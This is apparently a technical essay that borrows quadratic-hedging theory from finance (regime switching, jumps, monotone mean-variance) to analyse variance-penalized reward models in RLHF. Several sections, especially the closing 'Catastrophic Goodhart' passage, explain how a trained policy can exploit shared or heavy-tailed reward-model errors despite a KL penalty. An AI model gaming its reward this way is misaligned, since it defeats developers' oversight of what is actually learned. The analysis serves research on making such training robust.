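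These differences can determine whether the method helps. In the example where the noisiest of three responses was the best, only the PPO shortcut beat the reference policy, earning 1.78 compared with 1.48. The exact solution earned 1.45 and the published formula 1.25. The experiments probably avoided the formula's worst behavior because they trained policies on the penalized objective instead. A developer would run into that behavior by using the formula directly, for example to reweight a batch of sampled responses.

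*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and uses their average score as the benchmark for each. The paper's method estimates a noise variance for each score and gives noisier scores less weight. If the weights only shrink each score's distance from the average, an uncertain low score counts less against a response but never in its favor.

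Even with a benchmark, weighting the KL penalty does not correct a wrong score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy moves but does not improve the reward the policy pursues. Some recent large training runs have dropped the KL penalty, which would leave no penalty for the variance weights to scale.

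### Scoring against a reference response

The assumption of independent errors is false for the ten reward models used with GPT-2. They are ten final layers attached to one frozen network, so each applies its own weights to the same embedding. If two responses have similar embeddings, a layer that overrates one will tend to overrate the other.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* measured the variance of the gap between the scores of the better and worse responses to a prompt. It was 0.09 for reasoning prompts and 2.37 for chat prompts. If the errors on the two responses had been independent and equally large, the variances would have been about 9.4 and 8.4, respectively.

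Because the errors move together, one score can hedge another. Suppose three reward models score a new response 5, 3 and 1, and a reference response to the same prompt 4, 2 and 0. The variance of each response's score is 8/3, but the new response scores one point higher under all three models, so the variance of the difference is zero.

Shifting probability from the reference response to the new one is like buying one asset and selling another short, because their shared movements cancel. The hedge ratio is one, since each reward model adds its full offset to both scores.

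A diagonal covariance matrix, which keeps each response's variance but sets every covariance to zero, cannot use this. It gives the difference a variance of 8/3 + 8/3 = 16/3. If the limit on the variance of the improvement were 1/12, the policy could move only one-eighth of its probability to a response that every model prefers, whereas with the full covariance matrix it could move all of its probability.

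The hedge can also change which response looks safest. The table adds a third response, which all the models score at 2.5, and applies the ordinary variance penalty with λ = 0.3.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New response | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.2 |
| Third response | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| New response minus reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
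| Third response minus reference | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.67 | −0.3 |

The third response looks certain on raw scores and wins. When scores are measured relative to the reference response, the new response wins because the models disagree about whether the third is an improvement. If the models' zero points are arbitrary, only the relative scores are meaningful.

A full covariance matrix estimated from an ensemble can miss risk. With ten reward models, the estimate can have variance in at most nine independent directions, while a policy can move in far more. Any change that all ten models rate as the same improvement appears to have no risk, even if it exploits an error they share.

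Zhang and colleagues use a summary of the training embeddings to compute a covariance for any two responses, so they don't have to estimate the covariances from a handful of models. They penalize covariance with the policy's lead over the reference responses. This amounts to a penalty for covariance with the policy's average score and a bonus, which is the hedge, for covariance with the reference average.

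They compared versions of their method with and without reference responses, using GPT-4 as the judge and human annotators where its verdicts were inconsistent. The version with references won 74 comparisons and lost 17 on summaries of 100 Reddit posts. On 200 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 36.5% and lost 30.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Besides canceling shared errors, having good references to compare against may explain much of the improvement on summaries. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to the quality of the references, which was higher for the summaries. On that task, their method beat ordinary PPO by 75 to 18, but it beat a version of PPO that also used the references by only 55 to 39.

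The closest test of the covariances compared the full method with a variant that used the same uncertainty estimate but penalized each response separately. The full method won by 67 to 30 on summaries and by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue. Even this test does not isolate the effect of the covariances, because only the full method used reference responses.

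## A market that switches between regimes

Banerjee and colleagues give each response a fixed error variance, but a share's variance changes over time. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) reports that the average correlation between pairs of shares was 0.17 to 0.26 in calm periods such as 2017, and 0.83 to 0.92 in the 2008 crisis, the euro crisis and March 2020. Financial mathematicians describe such changes with regimes, which are states of the market that each have their own drift and volatility. The market switches between regimes at random, and nobody can buy or sell the regime itself.

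*Option Pricing and Hedging for Regime-Switching Geometric Brownian Motion Models* (Rémillard and Rubenthaler, 2023) fits two regimes to Apple's daily returns from January 2010 to April 2015. The share drifted upward at 48% a year with 19% volatility in the good regime, and downward at 34% a year with 45% volatility in the bad one. Good spells lasted about 17 trading days on average and bad ones about four, so Apple spent roughly a fifth of the time in the bad regime.

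### What trading can still remove

A variant of the two-step option shows how a change of regime affects a hedge. The trader again owes the square of the total price movement, but the first move is now up or down by 1 with equal probability. Before the second move, the market turns volatile with probability 1/4. If it does, the second move is up or down by 2 instead of 1. There is no drift.

The payment is

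first move² + 2 × first move × second move + second move².

The first term is always 1. The trader can cover the middle term exactly by holding 2 units after a rise and −2 after a fall. The last term is 1 in the calm regime and 4 in the volatile one, whichever way the price goes, so no holding covers it. The best plan starts with 2.75 and ends with 0.75 too much in the calm regime or 2.25 too little in the volatile one. Its average squared error is 1.69, compared with 8.69 without trading, a reduction of 81%.

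Within either regime the price has only two possible moves, so a trader who knew the regime in advance could match the claim exactly. The market is incomplete only because of the switch. The remaining error equals 1/4 × 3/4 × 3², where 3 is the difference between the claim's values in the two regimes.

Continuous trading leaves the same kind of unhedged risk. In *The optimal hedging in a semi-Markov modulated market*, Goswami, Patel and Shevgaonkar (2014) attribute the market's incompleteness to having two sources of randomness, price fluctuations and regime switches, but only one stock to trade. They use local risk-minimization, which lets the trader add or withdraw cash. While the market is calm, someone who has sold an option steadily withdraws a little cash, like an insurer collecting premiums. When the market turns volatile, the option's value jumps and the trader must add the difference.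 Goswami and colleagues prove that the remaining risk is the expected sum of the squared changes in the option's value at the switches, discounted to today.

In an example from Rémillard and Rubenthaler, a share costs $100 and a one-year call option pays any excess over $100. Volatility is 40% in one regime and 20% in the other, and the market switches once every two years on average. The option is worth $15.45 in the first regime and $11.52 in the second, so a switch on the first day would change its value by $3.93 even if the share price did not move.

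### One equation per regime

In a market with one regime, the hedger works backward from the end to find the sum needed at each moment and the weight L on a squared shortfall. With several regimes, both quantities have a separate value in each regime, and *Stochastic linear-quadratic control with a jump and regime switching* (Hu, Shi and Xu, 2022) gives an equation for each value. The switching rates couple these equations, because a hedger in a calm market must allow for the sum a volatile market would require.

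Their formula for the smallest possible average squared error has three parts. One is L times the squared difference between the starting sum and the sum needed, which is zero if the trader starts with the right amount. Another adds up, over the life of the claim,

switching rate × L in the new regime × (difference in the sum needed)².

The last part is risk that the traded assets cannot hedge even within a regime. It disappears in the simplest model, where the single stock's drift and volatility depend only on the regime and its price never jumps.

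For that model, Rémillard and Rubenthaler give an explicit equation for L. If t is the time left, sᵢ is the stock's Sharpe ratio in regime i and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from i to j, then

dLᵢ/dt = −sᵢ² × Lᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ × (Lⱼ − Lᵢ),

starting from L = 1 when no time is left. In their example the Sharpe ratios are 0.05 and 0.2, which makes L about 0.991 in the first regime and 0.967 in the second with a year to go. A shortfall therefore counts slightly less in the second regime.

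Simulation can also estimate the option's value, without solving for it directly. As in Schweizer's example, the starting sum is an average payment under adjusted probabilities, here called the variance-optimal measure. Under these probabilities, the stock earns only the riskless rate, and each switching rate is multiplied by the ratio of L in the new regime to L in the old one. In the example, the rate of 0.5 a year becomes about 0.488 for switches into the regime with the better Sharpe ratio and 0.512 for switches out of it. These rates change as expiry approaches. Rémillard and Rubenthaler simulated a million outcomes to obtain the option prices above, and made a further adjustment because interest rates also differed between regimes.

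Their method extends easily to several shares. For larger problems, *Deep Quadratic Hedging* (Gnoatto, Lavagnini and Picarelli, 2025) uses neural networks to solve the hedging equations with up to 100 assets, but it tests the method on volatility that varies continuously.

### When the regime is hidden

These formulas require the trader to know the current regime, but in practice traders see only prices. A hedge that simply left the regime out would have to depend on the whole price history, which Rémillard and Rubenthaler (2012), in *Optimal Hedging in Discrete Time*, consider impossible to implement. The usual solution is a filter, which updates the probability of each regime after every return:

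new probability of regime i ∝ likelihood of today's return in i × Σⱼ (old probability of j × probability of moving from j to i).

In the fitted Apple model, the probability of the bad regime was 4% on April 24, 2015, or 9% for the next trading day after allowing for a possible switch. If the share then fell by 1%, the filter would lower the probability to about 6%. A 4% fall would raise it to about 85%, because such a fall is very rare in the good regime, but the trader would already have taken the loss.

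Caccia and Rémillard (2017), in *Option Pricing and Hedging for Discrete Time Autoregressive Hidden Markov Model*, hedge as if the most probable regime were certain. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias, but weighting the regimes by their probabilities gave similar results. They say a more exact hedge, which would treat the probabilities as part of the market's state, becomes numerically intractable with more than two regimes. Yang, Yin and Zhang (2014), in *Mean-Variance Type Controls Involving a Hidden Markov Chain*, also use a filter to turn a hidden-regime problem into an observed one, then solve it numerically because closed formulas are not available.

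### How large the errors are

Caccia and Rémillard simulated 10,000 price paths with three hidden regimes, using parameters fitted to S&P 500 data from 2004 to the start of 2008. They hedged a three-month call option daily, with the share price starting at 100. Delta hedging, the standard comparison, uses the Black-Scholes formula, which assumes constant volatility.

| Hedge | Root mean squared error | Shortfall exceeded 1% of the time | Largest shortfall |
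|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes delta | 0.620 | 2.07 | 4.9 |
| Quadratic, one regime | 0.632 | 2.23 | 6.7 |
| Quadratic, hidden regimes | 0.559 | 1.99 | 6.5 |
| Quadratic, hidden regimes and dependence on the previous day's return | 0.411 | 1.53 | 13.0 |

Quadratic hedging without regimes did slightly worse than the standard hedge, while adding regimes reduced the typical error to about 10% below the standard hedge's. The hedge in the last row uses the model that generated the data, so it shows what a trader could achieve with the right model. It also had the largest single shortfall, more than twice the standard hedge's worst, so a low average squared error evidently does not rule out a very bad outcome.

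Drapeau and Zhang (2019), in *Pricing and Hedging Performance on Pegged FX Markets*, studied a currency peg like Hong Kong's, which holds the exchange rate in a narrow band. If the peg breaks, their second regime begins with a sudden price change and much higher volatility. In simulations of a six-month option, the average absolute error of the standard hedge was 0.149% of the strike price if the peg held and 1.460% if it broke. For the mean-variance hedge, the figures were 0.216% and 0.911%.

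Drapeau and Zhang conclude that mean-variance hedging is not appropriate here, but that conclusion depends on how likely a break is and how the error is measured. Their model implies a 9.5% chance of a break within six months. Weighted by that chance, the average absolute errors are almost equal, at 0.274% for the standard hedge and 0.282% for the mean-variance hedge. The average squared error, calculated from the errors' means and standard deviations, is about a third lower for the mean-variance hedge. With both hedges held fixed and only the chance of a break varied, the mean-variance hedge has the lower squared error when that chance is above about 3.4%, and the lower absolute error when it is above about 11%.

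In real markets, a relationship the hedge relies on may also weaken. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained reinforcement learning agents to hedge S&P 500 options and tested them on the years 2015 to 2023. The agents usually learned to hold less of the index than the Black-Scholes formula recommends, because option prices also respond to volatility, which tends to fall when the index rises. This often reduced losses, but it was costly on bad days in 2022, and it could increase the variance in 2023, when the volatility effect was unusually weak. Zernikov then reduced the agents' strategies to short formulas. These kept much of the advantage but failed in the same conditions, so the weakness lies in the strategy itself.

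### What the trader must know in advance

A regime-switching hedge needs a list of regimes, the rates of switching between them and the probability law of prices within each. The switching rates may depend on prices. *Instantaneous mean-variance hedging and instantaneous Sharpe ratio pricing* (Delong and Pelsser, 2018) allows for this because a falling market can make a crisis more likely.

Small errors in these inputs do limited damage. Pradhan and Rathia (2025), in *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models*, prove that the loss from using the wrong model vanishes as that model approaches the true one. But their theorem doesn't help a trader whose list of regimes omits an important one, because that model may be far from the true one.

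Caccia and Rémillard, for example, needed three regimes to model the S&P 500 up to the start of 2008, and three again for 2008 and 2009. The most volatile regime had an annual volatility of 19% in the first period and 56% in the second. A trader who fitted the model at the start of 2008 would have had the right number of regimes, but none of them would have described the crisis.

Weights can come from option prices as well as past frequencies. Drapeau and Zhang examined the Hong Kong peg from 2014 to early 2019. It held throughout, so the historical frequency of a break was zero. They inferred the chance of a break from option prices instead. Traders were paying for options that had value only if the exchange rate left its band.

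### Regimes in what people want

For a reward model, a regime is anything that changes what a score should be, such as the group of people giving the judgments, the domain of the prompt or a shift over time in what people want. Only one regime applies to a given user at a time, whereas RVPO's objectives all apply to the same response at once.

These cases need different treatment. The prompt often shows the domain, so a policy can answer a legal question and a coding question differently without compromising between them. But the reward model may not work in both domains, and Sun and colleagues found that an ensemble may not reveal when it doesn't.

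The user's group is harder to observe. The single standard deviation that Fang and colleagues predict for each response cannot distinguish mild disagreement spread across everyone from strong dislike in a small group. For that, the developer can apply the total variance formula, which here splits the variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within regimes + variance of the regime means.

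If the scores within each group vary because the reward model is uncertain, more comparisons from that group will reduce the first part. They will only measure the second part more precisely, because the groups really do want different things. With two regimes, the second part equals

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the means)²,

where p is the probability of one of them. The unhedgeable error in the two-step option had the same form. Trading removed the risk from price movements within each regime and left the difference between regimes. A policy has nothing to trade, but it can sometimes find out which regime it is in by asking the user a question. If the answer settles the matter, the second part disappears for that user.

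An ordinary ensemble can miss the second part completely. Suppose one response scores 2 with everybody, while another scores 3 with 90% of annotators and −1 with the rest. In the pooled comparisons, the second response would win about 66% of the time, so reward models trained on them would score it about 0.68 points higher. With enough data, the variance between the models would be close to zero even though a tenth of the annotators strongly dislike the response. To penalize that variation, the developer needs a separate reward model for each group, or one model that takes the group as an input. The groups' scores must also share a zero point and a scale. Measuring scores from a common reference response sets the zero point only by convention, and the comparisons provide no evidence that a point represents the same strength of preference in each group.

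### The weight of a rare regime

Call these responses A and B, and suppose the developer knows the group means and sets λ to 0.5. There is no variance within groups, so A's penalized score is always 2. B's penalized score depends on the probability of the rare regime.

| Probability of the rare regime | B's mean | B's variance | B's penalized score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | B |
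| 1% | 2.96 | 0.16 | 2.88 | B |
| 5% | 2.80 | 0.76 | 2.42 | B |
| 10% | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.88 | A |

Without a penalty, B would win until the rare regime's probability reached 25%, and the penalty lowers that threshold to about 8.9%. A developer who believes the probability is 1% when it is really 10% will choose B, although the same rule would choose A if given the true probability. Raising λ above about 6 would reverse the choice at 1%, but it would also make the penalty twelve times as large everywhere else. If the developer assigns the rare regime a probability of zero, no value of λ changes the choice.

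Hahami and colleagues used the variance penalty to approximate an entropic formula, and the penalty also understates how badly B does under that formula. With β at 1 to match λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives B a score of 2.57 at a probability of 1% and 1.15 at 10%. A scores higher once the probability exceeds about 3.2%. The two formulas differ because B's scores are far from normally distributed, with a small chance of a result well below the rest. Even the entropic formula gives no weight to a regime with zero probability, because the imagined adversary would incur an infinite KL penalty by introducing it.

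Zero weights can easily arise by accident. If a group makes up 1% of users and a developer recruits 50 annotators at random, the chance of recruiting nobody from that group is 61%. Recruitment is rarely random, so the true chance may be higher. A correct weight can also go out of date. In the Apple model, the bad regime had a long-run share of 20% but a probability of only 4% on the last day of data, and the forecast used to hedge the following month should start from 4%. Likewise, a policy that people will use for a year needs weights for that year, which may differ from the groups' shares in the comparisons used to train it.

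### V-REx and worst-group objectives

David Krueger and colleagues proposed a related penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Their method, V-REx, trains a model on data from several environments, such as different hospitals or kinds of image. It minimizes

sum of the environments' average losses + β × variance of those average losses,

where this β is simply the weight on the penalty. The idea is that future environments may differ from the training environments in the same ways that those differ from one another, only more so. A model that performs equally well in all of them should then be less vulnerable to a larger shift.

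V-REx penalizes only the variance between environments in the model's average performance, not the variance of each output. It gives every environment the same weight, however common it is. If the two regimes in the example were environments, a policy that always gave B would have a mean score of 1 and a variance of 4. With λ at 0.5, its penalized score would be −1, lower than that of a policy that always gave A, even if the rare regime almost never occurred. Equal weights avoid the need to estimate frequencies, but splitting one environment into two changes the weights.

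The penalty can also discourage an improvement. If a policy scores 2 in both environments and training raises one score to 8, the mean rises to 5 but the variance rises to 9. The penalized score falls from 2 to 0.5, although the policy does no worse in either environment.

A worst-group objective avoids this by using only the lowest group score. The improved policy still scores 2, so the objective neither penalizes nor rewards the gain. It chooses response A over B whenever the rare group is on the list, whether that group is 10% of users or one in a million. This is a sensible rule if the low score represents serious harm, but it gives up a lot to avoid that score if it represents only a mild dislike of bullet points.

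The lowest score is also sensitive to noise. Suppose ten groups all have a true score of 2 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The lowest estimate will average about 0.5, and training will concentrate on whichever group has it by chance. Small groups are the most affected because they supply the fewest comparisons, which makes their estimates the noisiest.

A developer can compromise by giving the weights a range and using the worst average within it. Similarly, Delong and Pelsser show that their form of mean-variance pricing is equivalent to taking the least favorable price over a limited set of models. If the rare regime's probability could be anything from 1% to 10%, B's worst average would be 2.6 and B would win. If it could be as high as 30%, B's worst average would be 1.8 and A would win. The developer no longer needs an exact probability, but still has to set an upper limit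 and name the regime. If the rare regime is missing from the list of groups, B's worst score is 3, and the worst-group rule also chooses B.

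## Prices that jump

Most of the regime-switching hedges assumed that prices move continuously and that only their drift and volatility change abruptly. But prices also jump, as when a currency peg breaks or a company receives a takeover bid overnight. A trader hedges by adjusting a holding a little at a time, and a jump leaves no time to adjust.

Suppose again that a trader owes the square of a price's total movement. As in the regime example, holding twice the movement so far leaves only the square of the next move to cover. If the price makes 10,000 moves, each up or down by 0.01, these squares add up to 1 on every path, so a trader who starts with 1 can pay the debt exactly. A single jump of 10 from the starting price adds 100 to the debt. The trader can set money aside for an average jump, but cannot know whether one will come or how large it will be.

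Bouzianis and Hughston (2020), in *Optimal Hedging in Incomplete Markets*, derive the least-squares hedge for prices that move continuously but also jump. They prove that each extra hedging asset improves the hedge unless the asset is redundant. In their simplest model, a jump has one of two sizes, and two hedging assets remove nearly all the risk if the continuous movement is small.

Quadratic hedging uses the same criterion when prices jump. In the general theory of Černý and Kallsen, the hedge ratio is still a covariance divided by a variance, and jumps increase that variance by their frequency times their average squared size. The best hedge is still a projection, but it can imply absurd prices.

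### A ticket with a negative price

Suppose a price moves once, by −1 with probability 0.3, +1 with probability 0.6 or +10 with probability 0.1. The average move is 1.3 and the variance is 9.21. Anyone who buys or shorts the asset could lose money, so the market offers no riskless profit.

A claim pays 1 after the large rise and nothing otherwise. Its covariance with the move is 0.87, so the hedge ratio is 0.87/9.21, or about 0.094. The average payment is 0.1 and the average trading gain is 0.123, so the best starting sum is −0.023, a small debt. This starting sum and holding minimize the average squared error. They leave the trader 0.117 short after the fall, 0.072 over after the small rise and 0.078 short after the large rise.

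The negative sum is harmless as part of a hedging plan but absurd as a price, because the seller would be paying customers 0.023 to take a ticket that might pay out and can't lose them money. Only prices between 0 and 1/11 give neither the buyer nor the seller a riskless profit.

The starting sum is the average payment when the true probabilities are replaced by weights of about 0.397 for the fall, 0.625 for the small rise and −0.023 for the large one. These weights add up to one and give the price no drift, but they form a signed measure because one of them is negative. The measure is variance-optimal, meaning that the ratios of its weights to the true probabilities vary less than those of any other weights that remove the drift.

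The negative weight comes from the pure investment problem, in which a trader starts with nothing and tries to finish with 1. The best holding is 1.3/10.9, or about 0.119 units. Each adjusted probability is the true probability multiplied by the distance left to the target, then rescaled so that the weights add up to one. A rise of 10 earns 1.19, which overshoots the target, so the remaining distance and the weight are both negative. The large rise would have a negative weight at any size above 3.

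Delbaen and Schachermayer (1995), in *The Variance-Optimal Martingale Measure for Continuous Processes*, prove that the variance-optimal weights are strictly positive when prices are continuous, provided that at least one set of strictly positive weights with finite variance removes the drift. Schweizer (1996), in *Approximation pricing and the variance-optimal martingale measure*, proves that the weights are non-negative for continuous prices and shows that some are typically negative in discrete time.

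The key step in the proof is that if a strategy's gain could end above 1, the trader would do better to sell everything when the gain first reached 1. A continuous gain must equal 1 before it can exceed it, but a gain that jumps can go straight from 0.9 to 1.5, so the trader has no chance to sell at 1.

### When a higher score lowers the reward

The variance penalty on reward scores has the same fault. Suppose two reward models both give response A a score of 1, but one gives response B a 1 and the other gives it a 9. With λ at 0.5, A's penalized score is 1. B's scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so its penalized score is 5 − 0.5 × 16 = −3. The penalty ranks A above B, although neither model scores A higher than B. B's penalized score is also lower than the score either model gave it.

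To see why, we can rewrite the penalized score as a worst case. Let r be a model's score and y the weight on that model, where the weights average 1. Then

mean − λ × variance = minimum over y of [average of y × r + (1/(4λ)) × average of (y − 1)²].

An adversary chooses the weights to make the response look bad, and pays a quadratic charge for moving them away from 1. Hahami and colleagues used a similar adversary but charged it by KL divergence. With the quadratic charge, the adversary's best choice is

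y = 1 − 2λ × (r − mean).

In this formula, y can be negative. A model's weight turns negative when its score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 1 point in the example. The scores of 1 and 9 have weights of 5 and −3, so the weighted average is (5 − 27)/2 = −11, and adding the charge of 8 gives −3. *Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Semimartingale Markets* (Li, Liang and Pang, 2024) applies the same identity to an investor's wealth and concludes that the possibility of negative weights is the fundamental reason mean-variance preferences can reject a better outcome.

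If one of k models scores a response slightly higher, the penalized score changes by y/k times the increase, where y is that model's weight. When y is negative, the higher score makes the policy less likely to give the response.

How often a model's weight turns negative depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the model must score a response more than 5 points above the mean, and with λ = 0.5, more than 1 point. Coste and colleagues used both values. The score gaps that Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured on chat prompts had a variance of 2.37. If those gaps follow a normal distribution, λ = 0.5 would give about a quarter of the models a negative weight. With λ = 50, the value that Hahami and colleagues' rule gives when β is 0.01, nearly every model that scores a response above the mean would have a negative weight.

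A standard-deviation penalty can fail in the same way, lowering a response's value when one model's score rises, but only if its coefficient κ exceeds 1/√(k − 1), where k is the number of models. For five models, the threshold is 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues used κ = 1, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean of five models' scores. Under that rule, a response that four models score at 0 and the fifth at 5 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so its value is −1. A response that all five score at 0 has a higher value, 0.

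One could defend the penalty's choice by treating disagreement between the models as a warning about the response. An investor knows what a portfolio will pay in each state, so more money in one state is simply better. A reward model's score is only an estimate, and a gap between 1 and 9 may mean that the response is unlike the training data and that both scores are unreliable. The score of 1 could then be too high, so the penalty need not follow every model's ranking. But this defense drops the reading of each model as a possible version of what people want, which was the reason for borrowing a variance from finance. It also requires disagreement to rise on unfamiliar text, and Sun and colleagues found that it barely did.

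### Forbidding negative weights

The obvious repair is to restrict the adversary to nonnegative weights. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) developed the resulting criterion for investors. It agrees with the mean-variance criterion wherever mean-variance is monotone, meaning that it never penalizes an improvement, and is the closest monotone approximation elsewhere.

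For the disputed response, the adversary now puts all the weight on the score of 1. The weights are 2 and 0, so the weighted average is 1. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.5 makes the response worth 1.5, which beats the agreed one.

Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, describe the same criterion as setting money aside. The investor may discard any part of a gain before applying the penalty, and chooses the amount that gives the remainder the highest value. In their example, a portfolio that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability has a Sharpe ratio of 0.811. One that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4 never pays less, but its ratio is 0.802. If the investor discards 0.9 from the largest payment, leaving 1.5, the ratio rises to 0.816. For the disputed response, it is best to lower the 9 to a 3, which gives a mean of 2, a variance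 of 1 and a value of 1.5.

The repaired criterion therefore ignores part of a high score but never lowers the response's value because of it. If the lower score is 1, every higher score from 3 upward gives the same value of 1.5. The entropic formula, which the variance penalty approximates, needs no such repair because it weights each model by exp(−score/β), which is always positive. With β = 1, it values the disputed response at 1.69. RVPO uses an exponential rule of this kind, called SoftMin, to combine its objectives.

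The repair also changes how much an investor buys. In the market with a possible rise of 10, a classical investor with λ = 0.5 holds 0.141 units, because with a larger holding the big gain would count as too much risk. The monotone investor, who can discard everything above 1.25, holds 0.417 units, nearly three times as many. Allowing the investor to discard gains raises the best Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.50.

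The monotone investor's adjusted probabilities are 0.5 for the fall, 0.5 for the small rise and zero for the large one. Under these probabilities, the price of the lottery ticket is zero. That is better than a negative price, but a seller who charged it would still receive nothing for the ticket.

### When the repair makes no difference

When prices move continuously, the classical and monotone mean-variance criteria lead to the same strategy. Trybuła and Zawisza (2019), in *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, proved this for a market whose conditions depend on a random factor that nobody can trade. Strub and Li, and later Du and Strub, extended the result to all markets with continuous prices, even when the investor's holdings are restricted.

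Jumps can separate the two criteria. Li, Liang and Pang (2022), in *Continuous-Time Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Jump-Diffusion Model*, solve both problems for a share that moves continuously and also jumps. The strategies agree if and only if no upward jump exceeds

total variance of the return per year / average excess return per year.

The classical investor takes the distance between current wealth and a target, divides it by this ratio, and holds that amount in the share. A jump larger than the ratio therefore carries wealth past the target. The classical investor then shorts the share, accepting an expected loss to bring wealth back down to the target, while the monotone investor sells the whole holding and stops trading.

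Such a jump would be extraordinary for most shares. With an excess return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, the ratio is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, so the share would have to rise by more than 50% at once. A takeover bid or a successful drug trial might cause a share to jump that much, but a stock index almost certainly would not.

Jumps alone do not make the criteria disagree. Li and colleagues (2024) prove that the two agree in every complete market, and that in an incomplete one they agree if and only if the variance-optimal weights are non-negative. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation*, had reached nearly the same conclusion by a different method, and also worked out when an investor can set money aside and improve the Sharpe ratio of what remains.

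The results for continuous prices give little reassurance about training a language model, because they depend on the investor being able to sell gradually as wealth approaches the target, and so never reaching the region where more money counts as worse. A policy can change how often it gives a response, but if the reward model scores that response 9, the policy cannot stop the score at 3. A failure that would take a 50% overnight rise in the stock market can therefore occur with ordinary reward scores.

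### Disasters that samples miss

The jumps so far have been gains for which a variance penalty is too large. The penalty can also be too small for rare losses. Suppose a response is harmless except that it causes a loss of 100 with probability 1 in 10,000. The variance over outcomes is 100² × 0.0001, or about 1. A coin flip that wins or loses 1 also has a variance of 1, so it gets about the same penalty.

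Even that penalty depends on knowing the disaster's probability. A set of 10,000 independent samples has a 37% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the estimated variance is zero. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives about the right variance, and a 26% chance of containing at least two, which gives an estimate of 2 or more. No λ can correct an estimate of zero, just as no λ could account for a regime with zero weight.

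An ensemble is much less likely to find a rare problem. If only one plausible reward model in 10,000 would detect a dangerous flaw, an ensemble of five independent draws would miss it 99.95% of the time.

Some hedging researchers now measure shortfalls separately from surpluses. The shortfall probability is the chance that the hedge ends below what the trader owes. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases. A larger gain can't worsen either measure, but a rare disaster can leave the shortfall probability low while making expected shortfall high.

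| Measure | Coin flip for 1 | Loss of 100, probability 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a loss | 50% | 0.01% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

By shortfall probability, the disaster is 5,000 times safer than the coin flip. Expected shortfall can rank either one as safer, depending on how much of the tail it averages over. Averaging over the worst 0.1% of cases gives the ranking most people would want, but only ten of 10,000 samples fall in that range, and the disaster may not be among them.

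Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging*, argue for moving from hedging error to shortfall probability. They tested two reinforcement learning methods, an adapted version of the older QLBS and a new one called RLOP, alongside three standard models, one of which allows for jumps. Each method hedged 28-day call options on SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, and XOP, one that holds energy shares, during the crash quarter at the start of 2020 and a calmer quarter in 2025. The table shows which method had the lowest root mean squared error and which the lowest shortfall probability.

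| Fund and quarter | Lowest error | Its shortfall probability | Lowest shortfall probability | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPY, early 2020 | QLBS, 5.62 | 100% | RLOP, 91% | 6.39 |
| XOP, early 2020 | RLOP, 0.36 | 96% | RLOP, 96% | 0.36 |
| SPY, spring 2025 | Black-Scholes, 6.07 | 97% | Jump model, 53% | 6.56 |
| XOP, spring 2025 | Black-Scholes, 1.38 | 58% | RLOP, 39% | 1.52 |

In three of the four cases, the better method depends on the measure. The contrast is greatest for SPY in 2025, where the jump model had a typical error 8% larger than Black-Scholes's but fell short only slightly more than half as often. But a quarter contains only about three separate 28-day periods, so differences such as 91% against 100% are weak evidence.

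These experiments also don't show what happens when a method trains on shortfall probability, which Chen and colleagues use in the evaluation but not in the formula for either method. Their reward for RLOP is minus the absolute or squared gap between the portfolio and the payoff, so it penalizes surpluses as much as shortfalls. The formula for their version of QLBS subtracts standard deviations.

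Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging*, extend the comparison to expected shortfall. They report that RLOP fell short less often in most of their tests and reduced extreme losses most clearly under market stress. They criticize earlier reinforcement learning work for focusing on the size of the worst losses and neglecting how often a hedge loses. Frequency may well matter more to a trading desk that must post more cash after every loss, but size matters more for a language model that could give dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, so a low shortfall probability would be falsely reassuring there.

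### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model can also, in rare cases, overrate a response by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how such errors affect the KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The paper distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

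An example shows the danger. Suppose a response's score overstates its quality by more than t with probability 1/t³, for t of 1 or more, and that the error is independent of quality. If the policy moves a small share of its probability to responses whose error exceeds t, the resulting KL divergence is at most 3 log t times that share.

| Error threshold t | Share of probability moved | Average score rises by at least | KL divergence at most |
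|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.28 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.041 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0055 |

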